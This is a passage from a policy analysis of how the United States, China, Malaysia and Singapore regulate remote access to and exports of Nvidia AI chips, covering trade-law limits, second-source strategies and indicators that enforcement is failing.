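or about 95 servers with eight GPUs each. An operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres count together. Nor does it help to put the chips inside a foreign-made server. If an operator starts serving a Chinese company after buying the chips for another purpose, that operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get one, which takes them to 17 February 2027. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

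A Malaysian company serving a Chinese one from Johor may never have dealt with an American, but it will probably obey the rules because it needs more chips. The agency also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status under its export rules.

The United States can plainly overrule Nvidia. The company announced that it would apply the rule worldwide, and Martin reports that it also asked Congress to give the rule a statutory basis. That request suggests some doubt about whether export law covers renting out computing time. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau of Industry and Security's claims about earlier deals "contestable". The bureau may not have been the rule's main author. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security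 Council wrote and directed the rule.

Power over the supplier has not guaranteed good enforcement. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the previous administration's worldwide licensing rule. Quartz (2026) reports that Reuters later examined whether Chinese AI companies had then obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling exporters that they still needed licences to supply such subsidiaries. The agency says that requirement dates from 2023, but an unknown number of chips may already have been shipped to them before the guidance came out.

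### China refuses chips and makes its own

China can't order Nvidia to sell it the best chips, so it has used its power as a customer. The July 2025 summons over the H20 led to no known change to the chip. Restrictions on buying had more effect. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. That November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips.

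The H200 shows what this approach can do and how little it costs Nvidia. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough supply. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered more than two million. But the Chinese government also had to approve the imports, and in early March Nvidia stopped making H200s while it waited. IFP reports that Nvidia used the production capacity for newer chips that American customers wanted. Later that month Nvidia's chief executive said approvals had arrived and production would restart.

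By November Nvidia was forecasting revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming it would sell no data-centre computing products to China. Beijing can keep Nvidia out of China, but during a chip shortage, doing so gives it little influence over what Nvidia does elsewhere.

China can make its own AI chips, but only in small quantities. IFP estimates that one million H200s would have given Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. Better software makes up for some of the shortfall. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek built competitive models by using memory and data more efficiently, even though export controls limited its computing power. Few other countries could copy China, which has a huge home market, its own chip designers and a government willing to make its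 companies use worse chips for years.

### Malaysia and Singapore receive the rules

Malaysia has 117 data centres, which could eventually draw up to 23,500 megawatts, according to its trade minister. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment it approved in that period. Malaysia makes none of the advanced chips that the data centres need.

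In November, Malaysia's government was responding to US measures on AI chips. On the 12th it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A day later, bankers were saying that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stopped (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). On the 18th the trade minister said that operators should comply with the American rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), while his government was still asking Washington what the rule required (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

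On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, along with six related firms. Malaysia helped enforce the decision on its own territory by having its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept a ban on Chinese or other companies investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said of the American condition that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its industry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Refusing the ban protects Malaysia's right to deal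 with other suppliers, but gives it no say over Nvidia's chips.

Singapore has offered more cooperation. It will help American officials check how companies there use chips (Tham (2026), *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*), and in return it wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng (2026), *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). It is also investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of Singapore's own law (Wong (2026), *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The investigation seems wise, because a country that finds and punishes fraud itself has a better case against letting foreign inspectors do it.

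| Government | What it can make Nvidia do | What it can't make Nvidia do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuse customers, check where chips go, change what it exports | Recover chips that smugglers already have |
| China | Stay out of the market, or wait for permission to enter | Sell chips that Washington forbids |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Follow local law on companies, customs and fraud | Sell against American rules, or change its firmware |

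Host states control land, electricity and building permits, which American cloud companies need. Malaysia could grant large grid connections only to operators that store reference values and have a plan for losing the vendor's support. This condition would bind companies with buildings in Malaysia, so it wouldn't depend on Nvidia's consent. Investors could avoid it by moving to Indonesia or Thailand, but less easily if those governments adopted the same condition.

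### Attempts to gain leverage

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools money from the EU and national governments to buy supercomputers. Its LUMI machine in Finland uses AMD's GPUs, and JUPITER in Germany, which opened in September 2025, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Pooling has given smaller countries a share in machines they could not have bought alone, and LUMI shows that a large public buyer can choose a supplier other than Nvidia. There is no public sign that either purchase gave Europe a say in who signs the firmware, but EuroHPC could ask for one in its next joint contract.

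The best precedent for a second source is the IBM personal computer. When IBM chose an Intel processor for it in the early 1980s, IBM wanted another company to be able to make the same chip, and in 1982 Intel agreed to share its designs with AMD. Intel stopped sharing a few years later, once it no longer needed to please IBM, and AMD spent years in court. But AMD kept enough rights to remain Intel's main competitor. A buyer should therefore demand a second source before it depends on the first supplier, and ensure that the second source's rights last beyond one generation of chips.

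Designing chips at home has produced less. The French company SiPearl developed the Rhea1 processor with European support, but JUPITER opened before it was ready. Rhea1 is a general processor, not an AI accelerator, and it relies on Arm's cores and TSMC's factories. Malaysia agreed in March 2025 to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, but it is too early to judge the results.

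The November rule may make such projects harder. It gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip when its designer is based in certain countries. Those countries appear to include the five that now need licences. A Malaysian design might therefore need American approval before TSMC would make it.

RISC-V, an open specification for the instructions a processor can run, removes one dependence because nobody has to buy a licence to use it. The organisation behind it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members who worried about trade restrictions. In 2025 EuroHPC began a €240 million project to develop RISC-V chips, including one for AI. None yet competes with Nvidia's in large data centres.

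The EU has also tried ordering its companies not to comply with certain American sanctions, through a law called the blocking statute. In 2018 it extended the statute to the sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. A similar order about chips would probably fail for the same reason.

### Protectionism and the limits of trade law

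The companies that hold remote control over AI chips are nearly all American, so the US government will see rules on remote control as penalizing American companies for their success. Some rules would do so unfairly. For example, a government that requires "sovereign" chips and then certifies only its national champion raises prices for hospitals to help a local company. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

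A rule based on who controls a chip is defensible because it applies to a domestic company with a signing key as much as to Nvidia. A fair test is whether the government would keep the rule if all the suppliers were domestic. The American rule is harder to defend by that standard because it exempts American-owned data centres in the five countries, although the US government can reasonably reply that it finds its own companies easier to supervise.

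World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how a country can regulate imports. It may not treat them worse than domestic goods, and its technical rules may not restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires. It should base those technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and let other members comment on drafts. An exception allows measures that protect essential security interests. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel held that governments can't simply declare that the exception applies. But the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can often block the result by appealing.

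Newer trade agreements can limit what a law requires of suppliers. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Malaysia and Singapore, forbids rules that require makers of commercial products to hand over private keys or secret design details of their cryptography as a condition of sale. An escrow duty that covered the signing key or the start-up code might break this rule. WTO rules on technical regulations don't apply to what a government specifies for its own purchases, which fall under separate and often looser rules. A CPTPP member may therefore be safer putting escrow in its procurement contracts and limiting the general law to logs, notices and reference values. Trade lawyers should review the draft before it goes to the supplier.

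### Signs that enforcement is failing

Regulators tend to count investigations and fines, which measure effort. These signs are more informative:

- Smuggled or non-compliant chips cost about the same as legal ones. If enforcement worked, sellers would charge a lot extra for the risk.
- Far more chips enter the country on paper than its data centres could power, or far fewer.
- The importer changes every year and never has any assets.
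- The supplier answers technical questions in meetings but won't put the answers in writing.
- The supplier pays its fines and the next firmware release has the same fault.
- Waivers outnumber refusals, or each deadline moves shortly before it arrives.
- Officials have to issue guidance explaining that a rule several years old still applies.
- Buyers ask the supplier, and not the regulator, what the law allows.

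American chip controls have shown several of these signs. Chatham House describes reports of widespread smuggling through third countries and says the policy has changed too often for allies to plan around it. A single sign may have an innocent cause. For example, Singapore's large recorded imports mostly reflect its role as a trading port.

A regulator can look for many of these signs with little extra work. When it buys GPUs from resellers to check their firmware, it can also record the price and the seller. Once a year, it should ask its hospitals and ministries what they would buy if the supplier were excluded, and when the replacements would arrive. If they have no answer, the supplier probably knows they have no ready alternative.
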